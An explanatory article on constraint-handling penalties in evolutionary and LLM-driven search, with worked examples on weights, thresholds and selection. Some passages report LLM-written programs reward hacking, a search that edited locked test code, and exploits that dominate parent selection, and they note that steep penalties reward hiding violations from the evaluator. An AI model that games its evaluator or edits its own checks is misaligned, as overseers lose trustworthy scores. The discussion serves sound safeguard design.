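# Governance penalties in the fitness functions of evolutionary search

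## How evolutionary search works and where a governance penalty enters

Evolutionary search is a family of computer methods for finding good solutions to problems that nobody knows how to solve directly. A program generates many candidate solutions, scores each one, keeps the better ones and makes new candidates by altering and combining them. The scoring rule is called the fitness function. Engineers and researchers use these methods to design factory schedules, robot movements, chip layouts and, more recently, computer programs.

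Most practical problems come with rules, such as a legal limit or a spending cap. One way to bring a rule into the search is to subtract something from the score of every candidate that breaks it. "Governance penalty" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, for such a deduction when the rule concerns conduct, safety, law or resources. Most of the technical literature uses the terms "constraint handling", "feasible" and "infeasible", whether the constraint is a statute or the strength of a welded beam. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but compliance with a statute is usually much harder to compute than the stress in a beam, which follows from a formula.

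### The loop in a genetic algorithm

The genetic algorithm is the most popular kind of evolutionary search. Suppose a delivery firm uses one to assign the day's 400 parcels to ten drivers. Each candidate solution is a list of 400 numbers, one for each parcel. The number identifies the driver who takes the parcel, or is zero if the parcel stays at the depot. A routing program turns the list into routes and driving times.

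1. Generation: the program fills, say, 100 lists at random.
2. Evaluation: the fitness function gives each list a score, here the number of parcels delivered.
3. Selection: the program picks parents from the 100 lists, and a higher score brings a better chance.
4. Variation: the program joins the first half of one parent to the second half of another (crossover) and changes a few entries at random (mutation). The new lists replace the weakest old ones, and the loop returns to step 2.

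This loop contains no information about drivers or the law. Michalewicz, in *A Survey of Constraint Handling Techniques in Evolutionary Computation Methods*, describes the evaluation function as the only link between the problem and the algorithm. Coello Coello (2002), in *Theoretical and numerical constraint-handling techniques used with evolutionary algorithms*, points out that evolutionary algorithms are inherently unconstrained optimisers, so the designer has to find a way to add constraints. If the firm's score counts only parcels, the loop will tend to produce plans with fourteen-hour days, because drivers deliver more parcels when they work longer.

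### When a language model writes the candidates

In LLM-driven evolutionary search, a large language model performs the variation step. The candidates are usually programs, sometimes prompts. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives a general description that fits most current systems. An evaluator runs a candidate x and returns a score s(x), along with by-products a(x) such as logs and error traces. A database stores every candidate with its results. At each step, a search strategy picks a parent from the database, an instruction for the kind of change to make, such as a small refinement or a redesign, and sometimes a few other candidates as inspiration. The model receives all this as a prompt and writes a new candidate, which the evaluator then scores.

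The model therefore receives earlier programs along with their scores. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's paper on its system of that name, gives an abbreviated example. The prompt contains an earlier image-classification program with an accuracy of 0.796, then the current program with 0.862, and a request for a new idea. The model replaces a few lines to add three blocks to the network and a form of regularisation. In most such systems, the model gets a single request and cannot run anything before it answers. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes an exception, in which an agent runs its own experiments between formal evaluations.

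Random mutation makes changes without using the score, which only affects selection, whereas a language model writes each change to raise the score. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 language models on eight tasks and found that the strongest worked as local refiners, making frequent small improvements near already good solutions. The novelty of a model's proposals did not predict its final result.

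A governance penalty therefore affects the search in two ways. It lowers a candidate's chance of becoming a parent, as in a genetic algorithm, and it changes the numbers in the prompt. If the prompt shows only a total score, the model may be unable to tell a penalty from poor performance. Listing the violation separately gives the model a specific problem to fix, though the model can also lower the listed number without obeying the rule.

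### Where a rule can act

A designer can build the rule into the process that creates candidates, so that every candidate obeys it. The firm's routing program, for example, could stop loading a van once its driver reaches nine hours. Michalewicz describes a numerical method of this type for linear constraints, which he and Janikow published in 1991. The search starts from feasible candidates. Mutation draws a new value only from the range the constraints allow, and crossover takes a weighted average of two parents, aX + (1 − a)Y with a between 0 and 1. In a convex region (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points), such an average is always feasible. The method needs no penalty, but it cannot handle non-convex regions.

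The equivalent in LLM-driven search is a limit on which code the model may change. *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark of search methods for geometry problems, lets the model edit four functions and keeps the resource accounting and the evaluator fixed. Such a limit needs to be enforced. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports on a search for rules that decide what a language model may drop from its working memory. Markers in the code showed which part was editable, but at iteration 1,264 of a long run the search changed test code that was supposed to be locked. The paper recommends stating the limit in the prompt and having the program that applies the edits reject any outside it.

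A hard filter rejects every candidate with a measured violation but does not change how candidates are generated. The optimisation literature calls this the "death penalty". It is simple, and according to Michalewicz it may work reasonably well when the feasible region is convex and makes up a fair share of the search space. In other cases he sees serious limitations. If the first population contains no feasible candidate, rejection leaves the algorithm nothing to improve. The easiest path to the best solution may also lead through infeasible ones. *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* (2022) adds that the method uses no information from the rejected candidates, requires many evaluations and has a low success rate. In the delivery example, a plan that keeps one driver out five minutes too long is rejected along with the plan full of fourteen-hour days,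 even if moving a single parcel would have made the first plan legal.

The remaining option is the penalty inside the score. In its basic form the fitness function becomes

F(x) = f(x) − w v(x)

Here x is the candidate and f(x) is its score on the task alone. The measured violation v(x) is how far x breaks the rule, as computed by the evaluator, and it is zero if the evaluator detects no breach. The penalty weight w is a positive number that converts units of violation into units of score. Selection uses only the result, F(x).

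Suppose a plan delivers 392 parcels but keeps one driver on the road for 10.5 hours and another for 9.5, when the limit is nine. The total excess is v(x) = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 hours. With a weight of 10 parcels per excess hour, F(x) = 392 − 20 = 372, so a plan that delivers 375 parcels with no excess would rank higher. With a weight of 5, the first plan would score 382 and rank above the second.

Coello Coello traces the idea to the mathematician Richard Courant in the 1940s, before evolutionary computing, and gives a general version for several rules at once. Each rule is written as g(x) ≤ 0, so the limit on hours becomes "hours − 9 ≤ 0". The violation of a rule is max[0, g(x)], normally raised to the power 1 or 2. Each violation has its own weight, and the weighted sum is subtracted from the score, or added to it if the aim is to minimise. This is an exterior penalty, which is zero for every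 feasible candidate and allows the search to start from infeasible ones. An interior penalty grows as a candidate approaches the boundary from the permitted side, and it requires a feasible starting point. Most researchers in the field prefer the exterior form, mainly because finding even one feasible solution can be very hard.

A penalty can also take into account how many constraints are broken. *A Constraint-Handling Technique for Genetic Algorithms using a Violation Factor* (2016) quotes a function by Coello that subtracts CV × w₁ + Viol × w₂, where CV is the total amount of violation and Viol is the number of constraints broken. If each driver's limit counts as one constraint, the plan above has CV = 2 and Viol = 2.

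This kind of penalty is "soft" because a candidate that breaks the rule gets a lower score but isn't eliminated. The scores can then guide the search toward candidates that follow the rule. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner et al., 2026), a study of mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, describes a conversation about a search that had stalled because partial success earned no credit. The user wanted to reward constructions that cover most of the required edges, but worried that the 99% case is very different from the 100% case. A member of the development team proposed a fairly high penalty for each missing edge, so that the search could move through incomplete constructions but still rank complete ones first.

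Many LLM-driven systems use something between a filter and a penalty, giving invalid candidates zero or some minimum fitness. Zhang and colleagues assign zero to any output that is invalid or unreadable. They then draw parents from the best fifth of the population with probability proportional to fitness, so a candidate at zero cannot be selected if any other in that group scores above zero. *A Hybrid GA LLM Framework for Structured Task Optimization* (2025) treats filters and penalties as interchangeable. Its validator either removes a candidate that breaks a hard constraint immediately or gives it a very low score.

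This is close to a hard filter, and like a hard filter it loses information because a near miss and a hopeless failure receive the same number. The two are not fully equivalent, though. In the search used by *Frontis-MA1* (2026), a system for machine-learning engineering, only programs with a positive reward can be parents for improvement or crossover, but the others go to a separate debugging step, where the model tries to fix them.

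### The rule, its wording and its measurement

All of these devices depend on a check, and the check may miss what the rule was meant to achieve. Suppose the delivery firm wants no tired drivers on the road. Its intended rule is that nobody drives more than nine hours without a night's rest, but the written rule, in the staff handbook, allows nine hours of driving per calendar day. The evaluator adds up each driver's hours above nine per calendar day, using travel times from a map without traffic data.

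In one plan, a driver sets out at 15:00 and drives until 09:00 the next morning, which is nine hours on each calendar day but eighteen in a row. This obeys the handbook as written, so v(x) is zero. In another plan, a driver crosses the city at rush hour, which takes 8.5 hours on the map and 10.5 on the road. This breaks the handbook even as written, but v(x) is again zero because it is calculated from the map time. The true violation, meaning the distance from the rule as intended, is positive in both plans, so neither is a compliant candidate. A hard filter that used the same calculation would pass both plans, and a van-loading routine that used it would produce them. The evaluator can also penalize a lawful plan, for example by counting a ferry crossing as driving time.

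A language model may supply the measurement. *Lyria* (2025), a framework that combines a genetic algorithm with language models, offers two ways to compute what it calls a penalized score. A symbolic verifier applies the stated criteria exactly. When a verifier is unavailable or would take too many resources, a language model can be prompted to estimate the score instead, but its estimate can differ from the correct value. The verifier is safer, but it checks only the criteria as written, so it would still accept a schedule that has a driver working through the night if no criterion forbids it.

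Reward hacking means scoring well on an evaluator without doing what the evaluator was meant to measure. Bäuerle and colleagues write that it is common in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and in evolutionary systems, and that the hacks can be particularly ingenious when a language model writes the code.

The broader principle is Goodhart's law. Writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In evolutionary search the fitness function is a target in every generation, so selection constantly favors candidates that exploit any gap between measured and true violation.

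Selection amplifies a hack because high-scoring programs are more likely to become parents. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one hack with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports a run on a transaction-scheduling task in which the 69 top-ranked programs all used the same exploit. Vesper, the system described in the first paper, has a second agent read the code of each candidate that passes evaluation, and bars flagged candidates from the parent pool.

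A plan can break a rule and win without being a reward hack. The evaluator may detect that a delivery plan exceeds nine hours and deduct the penalty, yet the plan still ranks first because the weight w is too small. Increasing w can correct this, but it has no effect on the plan in which the driver works through the night, because v(x) is zero for that plan and the penalty w v(x) is therefore zero for any w.

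## How the weight and form of a penalty decide which candidate wins

The weight needed to stop a detected violator from winning depends on what the violator gains by breaking the rule and on the size of its measured violation. Take three candidates. A scores 100 on the task and has a measured violation of 0. B scores 130 with a violation of 0.2, and C scores 180 with a violation of 1.0. Assume for now that the evaluator measures all three correctly, so A is compliant and the other two are not. The basic formula, F(x) = f(x) − w v(x), then gives these results:

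| Penalty weight w | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 130 | 180 | C |
| 50 | 100 | 120 | 130 | C |
| 100 | 100 | 110 | 80 | B |
| 160 | 100 | 98 | 20 | A |

A's score is the same at every weight. Each extra unit of weight lowers C's score by a full point but B's by only a fifth of a point, so at a moderate weight C, the serious offender, loses and B, the minor one, is in front.

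### The weight threshold

Let f* be the score of the best compliant candidate. It beats a violator x when f* > f(x) − w v(x), which rearranges to

w > (f(x) − f*) / v(x)

The right-hand side is the violator's gain per unit of measured violation. For C it is (180 − 100)/1.0 = 80, and for B it is (130 − 100)/0.2 = 150. A has to beat both, so the threshold is the larger figure, 150. In general, the threshold is the largest such ratio among all violators. Here B sets the threshold, although its violation is only a fifth of C's. A designer who looked only at C, the worst violator, might choose a weight of 90, and B would win.

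Dividing the difference in score by the difference in violation gives the weight at which any two candidates change places. For B and C, it is 50/0.8 = 62.5. Runarsson and Yao (2000), in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, call this weight the pair's critical penalty coefficient. Changing the weight affects the ranking only between the lowest and highest of these coefficients, here 62.5 and 150. Below that range, the ranking follows the task score alone (C, B, A), which they call underpenalization. Above it, the violation decides every comparison that involves a violator, which they call overpenalization.

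The bounds can change during a search. Suppose mutation produces a candidate that scores 140 with a violation of 0.05. Its gain over A per unit of violation is 40/0.05 = 800, so at a weight of 160 it would beat A by 132 to 100. Suppose instead that the search finds a compliant candidate with a score of 120. The ratios for B and C fall to 50 and 60, and any weight above 60 is now enough for the compliant candidate to win. Runarsson and Yao stress that both bounds depend on the problem and may change from one generation to the next.

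Coello Coello reports a rule of thumb from the literature, the minimum penalty rule, which says the penalty should be just large enough to keep a violator from being the best solution. In the example, that means a weight slightly over 150. The rule is hard to apply because the designer rarely knows the best compliant score or where the boundary of the permitted region lies. In many applications, a simulator determines whether a candidate is feasible, and the designer has no formula to inspect.

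### A violation that the evaluator misses

Another candidate, D, scores 150. D breaks the rule, but its measured violation is 0, like that of the delivery plan in which a driver works through the night. Its fitness is therefore 150 at every weight. B's fitness is lower than that even without a penalty, and C's falls below it once w exceeds 30, so D wins at every weight above 30, including 50, 100 and 160. The threshold formula gives no threshold for D because it would require dividing a gain of 50 by zero.

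Any further increase in the weight lowers the scores of only B and C, whose violations the evaluator detects. At any weight above 150, the order is D, A, B, C. The penalty seems to have worked to anyone who looks only at measured violations, because the top two candidates both have a measured violation of zero.

A heavier penalty also increases the reward for concealment. At a weight of 160, any change that eliminates C's measured violation saves it 160 points. A change that makes C obey the rule will probably lower its task score, say to A's 100, while one that only moves the breach outside what the evaluator measures leaves the score at 180. The concealed version is then 80 points ahead of the compliant one at every weight, because the penalty is zero for both.

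### Linear, quadratic and other additive forms

The penalty in the example is linear, so doubling the violation doubles the penalty. Many designers square the violation instead. Maximising x subject to x being at most 1 is a simple problem that shows the difference. The violation is x − 1 when x exceeds 1 and zero otherwise.

With a linear penalty, the fitness above the limit is x − w(x − 1), which changes by 1 − w for each unit of x. If w is below 1, the fitness keeps rising and the search favors ever larger values. If w is 1, all values from 1 upward tie. If w is above 1, the best value is x = 1. This agrees with the threshold formula, because every candidate above the limit gains x − 1 and violates the limit by x − 1, so the ratio of gain to violation is always 1.

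With a quadratic penalty, the fitness above the limit is x − w(x − 1)². Its slope is 1 − 2w(x − 1), which reaches zero at

x = 1 + 1/(2w)

The best value of x is 1.05 at a weight of 10 and 1.005 at a weight of 100. It is always slightly over the limit of 1 because the penalty squares the excess, which makes a small excess much smaller. At a weight of 10, an excess of 0.01 adds 0.01 points, and the penalty subtracts only 0.001. The ratio in the threshold formula becomes (x − 1)/(x − 1)², or 1/(x − 1), which grows without bound as x approaches the limit, so no finite weight is large enough to keep the best value within it.

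Kulkarni, Kulkarni and colleagues (2016) explain in *Constrained Cohort Intelligence using Static and Dynamic Penalty Function Approach* that a penalty is called "exact" if it recovers the true constrained solution at a finite weight. Their static penalty for inequality constraints is quadratic. One of their examples amounts to maximising the product of two numbers whose sum may not exceed 4, and the correct answer is 2 and 2. With their penalty at a weight of 10, a short calculation gives about 2.05 for each number, or a sum of about 4.10. On G07, a standard minimisation benchmark with only inequality constraints, they list a best result of 24.30437 against a known minimum of 24.306. A result below the known minimum suggests a slight breach of at least one constraint, which is how a quadratic penalty behaves.

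Whether such a breach matters depends on the rule. An engineer can allow for it by giving the search a limit of 0.95 instead of 1, and at a weight of 10 the result is then 1.00. This works only if the engineer can estimate the overshoot. If a statute makes any excess over the limit unlawful, the linear form is safer, provided the weight is above the threshold.

In the example with A, B and C, squaring the violations reduces B's from 0.2 to 0.04 and leaves C's at 1. The threshold rises from 150 to 30/0.04 = 750, so at a weight of 160 B wins with 123.6. A flat penalty is the same for every violator, so C stays 50 points ahead of B and B can never win. To stop both of them from winning, the flat penalty only has to exceed C's gain of 80, the larger of the two.

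Coello Coello describes a more elaborate quadratic scheme by Homaifar and colleagues, in which the user defines several levels of violation and gives higher levels larger coefficients. Its main drawback is that it needs many parameters, 30 for just six constraints with two levels each.

If a penalty grows too slowly, the candidate that violates a constraint most can win. *A Comparison of GAs Penalizing Infeasible Solutions and Repairing Infeasible Solutions*, by He, Zhou and Yao, analyses three penalties that Michalewicz had tried on the knapsack problem, which asks for the most profitable set of items that a bag of limited capacity can hold. One penalty grows with the logarithm of the excess weight, one in proportion to it and one with its square. The paper proves that when the capacity is small, a bag containing every item scores higher under the logarithmic penalty than the best packing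 within the limit, because each further item adds its full profit while the penalty barely increases.

One of their examples has an odd number of items, each with a profit of 1 and a weight of 1, and a capacity of half the total weight. With 101 items the capacity is 50.5, so the best bag within capacity holds 50 items and scores 50. They show that every overloaded bag scores exactly 50.5 under the linear penalty. Under the logarithmic penalty the full bag wins with about 97.1, and under the quadratic penalty a bag of 51 items wins with 50.75. An overloaded bag therefore wins under all three penalties, but the quadratic winner is over the limit by one item and the logarithmic winner by 51. The linear penalty has a coefficient of 1 in this example, and it would need one above 2 for the 50-item bag to win, because the 51st item adds one point of profit but only 0.5 of excess weight.

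The way a designer writes the limit can change the threshold too. Zheng (2024), in *Proven Advantage of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms*, studies strings of zeros and ones. The score is the number of ones. A second count must reach a limit ε, and in the last part of the string each additional one raises the score by one and lowers the second count by one. When the limit rules out the string of all ones, a linear penalty with a weight below 1 has no effect on the winner, which is still that string. The penalised and the constrained problem have the same solutions only when the weight exceeds

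1 / (ε + 1 − ⌈ε⌉)

where ⌈ε⌉ is ε rounded up to a whole number. For a limit of 8 the threshold is 1. For a limit of 7.1 it is 10, because a string with a count of 7 misses the limit by only 0.1 and gains a full point. Counts are whole numbers, so the two limits permit exactly the same strings. The designer who writes 7.1 still needs ten times the weight.

### Multiplicative penalties

A penalty can also multiply the score by a factor below one. Tanugula, Chintapalli and Chandra (2025), in *Lark*, use this form in an LLM-driven search for strategies that several groups of stakeholders can accept. Simulated stakeholders rank the candidate strategies, and a weighted points system turns their rankings into a score B(x) for each one. The system then reduces the score of any strategy that is too long, measuring length in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model processes:

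R(x) = B(x) · (1 − λ · max(0, (T(x) − T_target) / T_target))

T(x) is the length of the strategy, T_target is the permitted length, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the penalty weight. The violation is the overrun as a fraction of the permitted length.

For illustration, set the target at 500 tokens and compare a strategy that scores 6 and stays within it with one that scores 8 and runs to 750 tokens. The overrun is 0.5. At λ = 0.4 the long strategy keeps 80% of its score and wins with 6.4. At λ = 0.6 it keeps 70%, which gives 5.6, and it loses. The two tie at λ = 0.5. In general the compliant candidate wins when

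λ > (1 − f*/f(x)) / v(x)

Here only the ratio of the two scores matters, so the designer can rescale the score without adjusting the weight. A strong strategy loses more points than a weak one for the same overrun. At λ = 0.6, a strategy with a score of 4 and 750 tokens would lose 1.2 points, half as many as the strategy with a score of 8.

Again, the smaller the violation, the larger λ must be to make the violating candidate lose. If the strategy that scores 8 ran to only 550 tokens, the threshold would be 0.25/0.1 = 2.5, but Lark's λ cannot exceed 1, so the strategy would win at every permitted setting. This fits the stated aim of encouraging brevity without excluding good but wordy strategies, but it would be a poor design for a rule that must never be broken.

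Very long texts cause a different problem, because the formula has no lower bound. At λ = 0.5, the factor reaches zero at 1,500 tokens and −0.5 at 2,000. At 2,000 tokens, a strategy with a base score of 8 receives −4 and one with a base score of 4 receives −2, so the better strategy ranks lower. A floor at zero would prevent the reversal.

For A, B and C, the multiplicative form gives thresholds of about 1.15 for B and 0.44 for C, so B again determines the threshold. D keeps its 150 because its measured violation is zero, which makes the factor one.

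Tanugula and his co-authors ran Lark with and without the token penalty on 30 synthetic scenarios, with a language model as judge. The full system's mean score was 29.4 out of 50, and removing the penalty lowered it by 2.2 points. They describe the work as preliminary. They compared the penalty only with its absence, so the experiment doesn't show which weight is best.

### What too much weight does

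Any weight above the threshold makes the best compliant candidate win among the candidates that already exist. But a very large weight can make it harder to find good compliant candidates, because the search may have to pass through violators to reach them.

Suppose a rotor can reach a speed of 9 but is permitted to run only at speeds from 0 to 3 or from 5 to 8, because speeds between those ranges make it vibrate. Its fitness is ten points per unit of speed, minus a weight w times the distance to the nearest permitted speed. The search changes the speed by at most one unit at a time and keeps a change only if the fitness rises. A step from 3 to 4 changes the fitness from 30 to 40 − w. If w is below 10, the search takes that step and continues upward, but it ends at the forbidden speed of 9, where the fitness of 90 − w is higher than the 80 points at 8. If w is above 10, the permitted speed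 of 8 has the highest fitness, but a search that starts in the lower range stops at 3. No fixed weight lets such a search cross the gap and also stop at 8, which is one reason for schedules that raise the weight during the run.

Runarsson and Yao describe candidates that violate constraints as possible bridges between separate feasible regions. In the rotor example, a larger mutation could jump the gap, so a high penalty weight does not always trap a search. It does make the search depend on such jumps. *Usefulness of infeasible solutions in evolutionary search* (While and Hingston, 2013) re-examined earlier theoretical work and concluded that keeping infeasible solutions affects the probability of finding the best solution at all more than it affects how running time grows with problem size.

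Even with a single feasible region, a high penalty weight can harm the search. The best solution often lies on the boundary of what the rules permit, because the rules that matter are usually the ones that limit the score. Coello Coello explains that a very high penalty quickly pushes the population into the interior of the permitted region, and the search then has trouble moving back to the boundary. A candidate like B, which gains 30 points through a small breach, may be one modest change away from a compliant candidate better than A, and the search loses that starting point if selection removes B at once.

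When the whole population breaks the rule, the form of the penalty matters more than its size. Coello Coello discusses a scheme by Kuri Morales that gives every infeasible candidate a fitness based only on how many constraints it satisfies, with a constant of one billion. A candidate that narrowly misses a constraint can therefore tie with one that misses it badly, as both would under a flat minimum score. In one reported problem, the first generation contained no feasible candidates, and a separate genetic algorithm had to produce a starting population. Coello Coello also cites guidelines by Richardson and colleagues, who found that penalties based on distance from feasibility work better than those based on the number of broken constraints. They considered counting alone unlikely to produce any solution when a problem has few constraints and few feasible solutions.

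A very large penalty can still guide the search if it is graded. *Improved Runtime Results for Simple Randomised Search Heuristics on Linear Functions* (2020) analyses a minimisation problem with a penalty of (B − b(x)) · (n·w_max + 1), where B − b(x) is the shortfall from a required level. The penalty ranks every infeasible candidate below every feasible one, but it shrinks as the shortfall shrinks, so the search can reach the feasible region. An extreme weight does, however, remove information about the task. At any weight above 12,000, a candidate that scores 10 with a violation of 0.19 outranks B, which scores 130 with a violation of 0.2.

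Excessive weight can also favour candidates that do almost nothing. In the delivery example, a plan that leaves every parcel at the depot scores zero and breaks no limit on driving hours. Another plan delivers 390 parcels but keeps one driver out two minutes too long. At a weight of 12,000 parcels per excess hour, those two minutes incur a penalty of 400, so the second plan scores −10 and loses to the idle one. Any compliant plan that delivers even one parcel would beat the idle plan, so the idle plan is a danger mainly when compliant plans that deliver anything are hard to find, or when the evaluator wrongly reports violations in them.

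The danger is greater when the penalty applies to activity itself, with no free allowance. A well-known case is genetic programming, evolutionary search in which the candidates are programs. The programs tend to grow longer without getting better, so designers often subtract a small amount from a program's score for each node, or elementary operation. Suppose a 40-node program solves 90 of 100 test cases, while a one-node program that always returns the same answer solves 55. With a charge of 0.5 per node, the long program wins by 70 to 54.5. With a charge of 1, the one-node program wins by 54 to 50.

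Even a charge below that point can keep the search from reaching the 40-node program. At 0.7 per node, that program would still beat the constant answer, 62 to 54.3. But suppose the path to it leads through a 12-node program that solves 62 cases. The 12-node program scores 62 − 8.4 = 53.6, slightly less than the constant answer, so selection works against it.

Zheng proves a related result for plain weighted sums of two counts, where the second count affects the sum at every level, not only below a limit. The best string is one of two extremes for every setting of the weights but one, at which all the compromises between them tie. A penalty only on nodes above a size limit would leave the search free to use as many nodes as the limit allows.

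### Selection by rank and selection by score

The effect of a larger weight also depends on how the algorithm turns fitness into a chance of becoming a parent. Rank-based selection uses only the order of the candidates. It might give the first of three a chance of 1/2, the second 1/3 and the third 1/6. Fitness-proportionate (roulette-wheel) selection gives each candidate a chance equal to its share of the total fitness. Kulkarni and colleagues apply roulette-wheel selection to the inverse of the penalised score, because they minimise that score.

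At penalty weights above 150, the order of A, B and C no longer changes, so each candidate's chance under rank-based selection stays the same. Under proportionate selection, the chances still change with the weight. The table lists the chances of A, B and C in that order, counting negative fitness as zero.

| Weight | Fitness of A, B, C | Rank-based chances | Proportionate chances |
|---|---|---|---|
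| 160 | 100, 98, 20 | 50%, 33%, 17% | 46%, 45%, 9% |
| 400 | 100, 50, −220 | 50%, 33%, 17% | 67%, 33%, 0% |
| 650 | 100, 0, −470 | 50%, 33%, 17% | 100%, 0%, 0% |

At a weight of 160, A has the highest fitness, but under proportionate selection B is almost as likely to become a parent. When D is added to the population, the same selection method chooses it as a parent 30% of the time at a weight of 50, 41% at 160 and 60% from 650 upward. Each increase in weight makes detected violators less likely to become parents, and most of the probability they lose goes to D, the undetected violator.

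Some programs handle negative scores by adding a constant to every score so that the lowest becomes zero, which can produce odd results. At a weight of 1,000, A, B and C have fitness values of 100, −70 and −820, which become 920, 750 and 0. B then has a 45% chance of becoming a parent, as high as at a weight of 160, because C's huge penalty adds 820 to every score and makes the difference between A and B relatively small. For the same reason, two compliant candidates with scores of 100 and 90 would have almost equal chances.

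Tanugula and colleagues use both principles in Lark. The system keeps the top k strategies, so survival into the next generation depends on the order of the scores. The chance that a strategy is duplicated depends on how far its score lies above or below the population mean. If this duplication rule were applied to A, B and C with the additive penalty, doubling the weight from 160 to 320 would make B more likely to be duplicated. B's score would fall from 98 to 66, but the mean would fall from 72.7 to 8.7 because of C, so B's lead over the mean would grow from 25 to 57.

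In LLM-driven search, raising the penalty weight can affect the results even when selection is rank-based and the ranking stays the same, because any total scores shown in the prompt still change. For example, B's total falls from 98 at a weight of 160 to 50 at a weight of 400.

### Penalty weights and running time

Zheng has proved how the weight affects the time needed by randomised local search, which flips one position in a string at a time and keeps the new string if its fitness is at least as high. With a weight above the threshold, the expected number of evaluations needed to find the constrained optimum grows no faster than n ln n, where n is the length of the string. The search accepts the same moves at every weight above the threshold, so raising the weight further doesn't change its speed. This problem has no gap between feasible regions that a high weight could stop the search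 from crossing.

If the penalty's weight is too low, the expected time to find the best lawful candidate can be infinite. He and colleagues consider an algorithm that holds one candidate and replaces it only with one of at least equal fitness. If it reaches a violator that is fitter than the best lawful packing of the knapsack, it will never accept that packing. The expected time is finite for an algorithm that keeps a population and gives weaker candidates some chance of surviving, because selection can retain the best lawful packing even when a violator is fitter.

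Zhou and He (2007), in *A runtime analysis of evolutionary algorithms for constrained optimization problems*, found no general rule favouring high or low penalty coefficients. Some of their examples benefit greatly from a higher coefficient and others from a lower one. For the knapsack problem, the algorithm's mean time to first reach the optimum ranges from polynomial to exponential in the problem size, depending on the coefficient. With 50 items, for example, n² is 2,500, while 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵.

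## Constraint handling without a fixed penalty weight

The weight threshold can move during a run, so researchers have tried changing the weight as the run proceeds, or dropping it and ranking candidates with a rule that uses score and violation separately.

### Penalties that change during the run

The simplest schedule raises the weight with the generation number t. Joines and Houck proposed a version that Vaz, Lavinas and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Constraint Handling Techniques in Real-world Problems on MOEA/D with Limited Budget*, tested against several alternatives. For a score to be maximised, it is

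F(x) = f(x) − (c t)^α v(x)

The user chooses the constants c and α. With c = 0.5 and α = 2, the weight reaches 64 in generation 16 and 156 in generation 25. Of the three candidates used earlier, A (score 100, violation 0), B (130, 0.2) and C (180, 1.0), C leads for the first 15 generations, B from generation 16 to 24, and A from then on. The minor violator B stays ahead of A for longer than the serious violator C does, which gives the search time to turn a near miss such as B into a lawful candidate.

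The same schedule can solve the rotor problem, in which a band of forbidden speeds separates two permitted ranges. Until generation 6, the weight is below 10 and a search at speed 3 can step into the band. If it crosses in time, it climbs to 9, which is also forbidden, then steps back to the permitted speed of 8 once the weight passes 10. A search still in the lower range in generation 7 gets no further than 3.

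Runarsson and Yao expect such schedules to work when the best candidate overall lies close to the best one that obeys the rules. If the two are far apart, the low early weight drives the population toward the wrong region. In the delivery example, the early generations would fill with fourteen-hour days, and the best fourteen-hour plans may have little in common with the best nine-hour ones. The designer also has to find c and α by trial and error. Vaz and colleagues proposed a cruder schedule, with no penalty for the first 25 generations, a weight of 1 for the next 25, and a weight of 1,000 after that.

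An adaptive penalty depends on the state of the population instead of the clock. Tessema and Yen's scheme, which Vaz and colleagues also tested, minimises a cost and needs no constants from the user. Let q(x) be a candidate's cost on the task, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, v(x) its violation on the same scale, and r the share of the population that is feasible. A feasible candidate keeps its cost q(x). A violator gets

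√(q(x)² + v(x)²) + (1 − r) v(x) + r q(x)

If no candidate is feasible, v(x) alone determines the ranking. Applying the scheme to A, B and C requires converting their scores into costs of 1, 0.625 and 0. When a tenth of the population is feasible, the adjusted costs are 1.00 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.90 for C, so B ranks first. When four fifths are feasible, A ranks first at 1.00, and B and C are both at about 1.20. The scheme therefore keeps candidates with small violations while feasible ones are scarce. Once feasible candidates are plentiful, it penalizes large violations less and penalizes violators more for doing the task badly.

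Other adaptive schemes need constants, such as the number of generations over which to monitor the population, and *A Review on Constraint Handling Techniques for Population-based Algorithms* treats this as a drawback. The review also describes a design that evolves the penalty factors in a second population, similar to the co-evolved auditors in the tax research discussed below.

Adapting the penalty weights doesn't fix a search that performs poorly for other reasons. Aickelin (1999), in *Genetic Algorithms for Multiple-Choice Optimisation Problems*, drew up weekly rosters for nurses in a large British hospital, with strict minimum staffing for each shift and grade. He gave a standard genetic algorithm penalty weights that adapted as the population developed, and it still failed. He attributed the failure to epistasis, where the value of one part of a solution depends on the other parts.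 His best method used a separate decoding routine to build the roster, and had a better than 99% chance of finding a feasible roster within a few per cent of the optimum.

### Ranking rules without a weight

Under rank-based selection, a penalty weight affects the search only by changing how candidates are ranked. *Constrained evolutionary optimization*, a book chapter on penalty methods, concludes that changing the penalty method is equivalent to changing the selection scheme. A designer can therefore omit the weight and define the ranking directly.

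Kalyanmoy Deb did so in 2000 with three feasibility rules, which Ameca-Alducin, Hasani-Shoreh and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Constraint Handling Techniques for Dynamic Constrained Optimization Problems*, describe as among the most popular techniques in the field:

- Of two feasible candidates, the one with the higher score wins.
- A feasible candidate beats an infeasible one.
- Of two infeasible candidates, the one with the smaller total violation wins.

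These rules rank the three candidates in the order A, B, C, just as any weight above 150 would, but the designer doesn't need to know that threshold. Violators survive only if places remain after the feasible candidates, and those with the smallest violations fill them first. When a population has no feasible candidate, the third rule leads the search toward the permitted region, which a hard filter can't do. As with a very high weight, though, the search may discard a promising near miss. In their review, Rahimi and colleagues warn of premature convergence and say that such a search sometimes needs unusually high mutation rates to keep enough variety.

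Takahama and Sakai softened the rules with a tolerance ε. Their epsilon-level comparison of two candidates x and y works as follows:

- If v(x) and v(y) are both at most ε, or equal to each other, the higher score wins.
- Otherwise the smaller violation wins.

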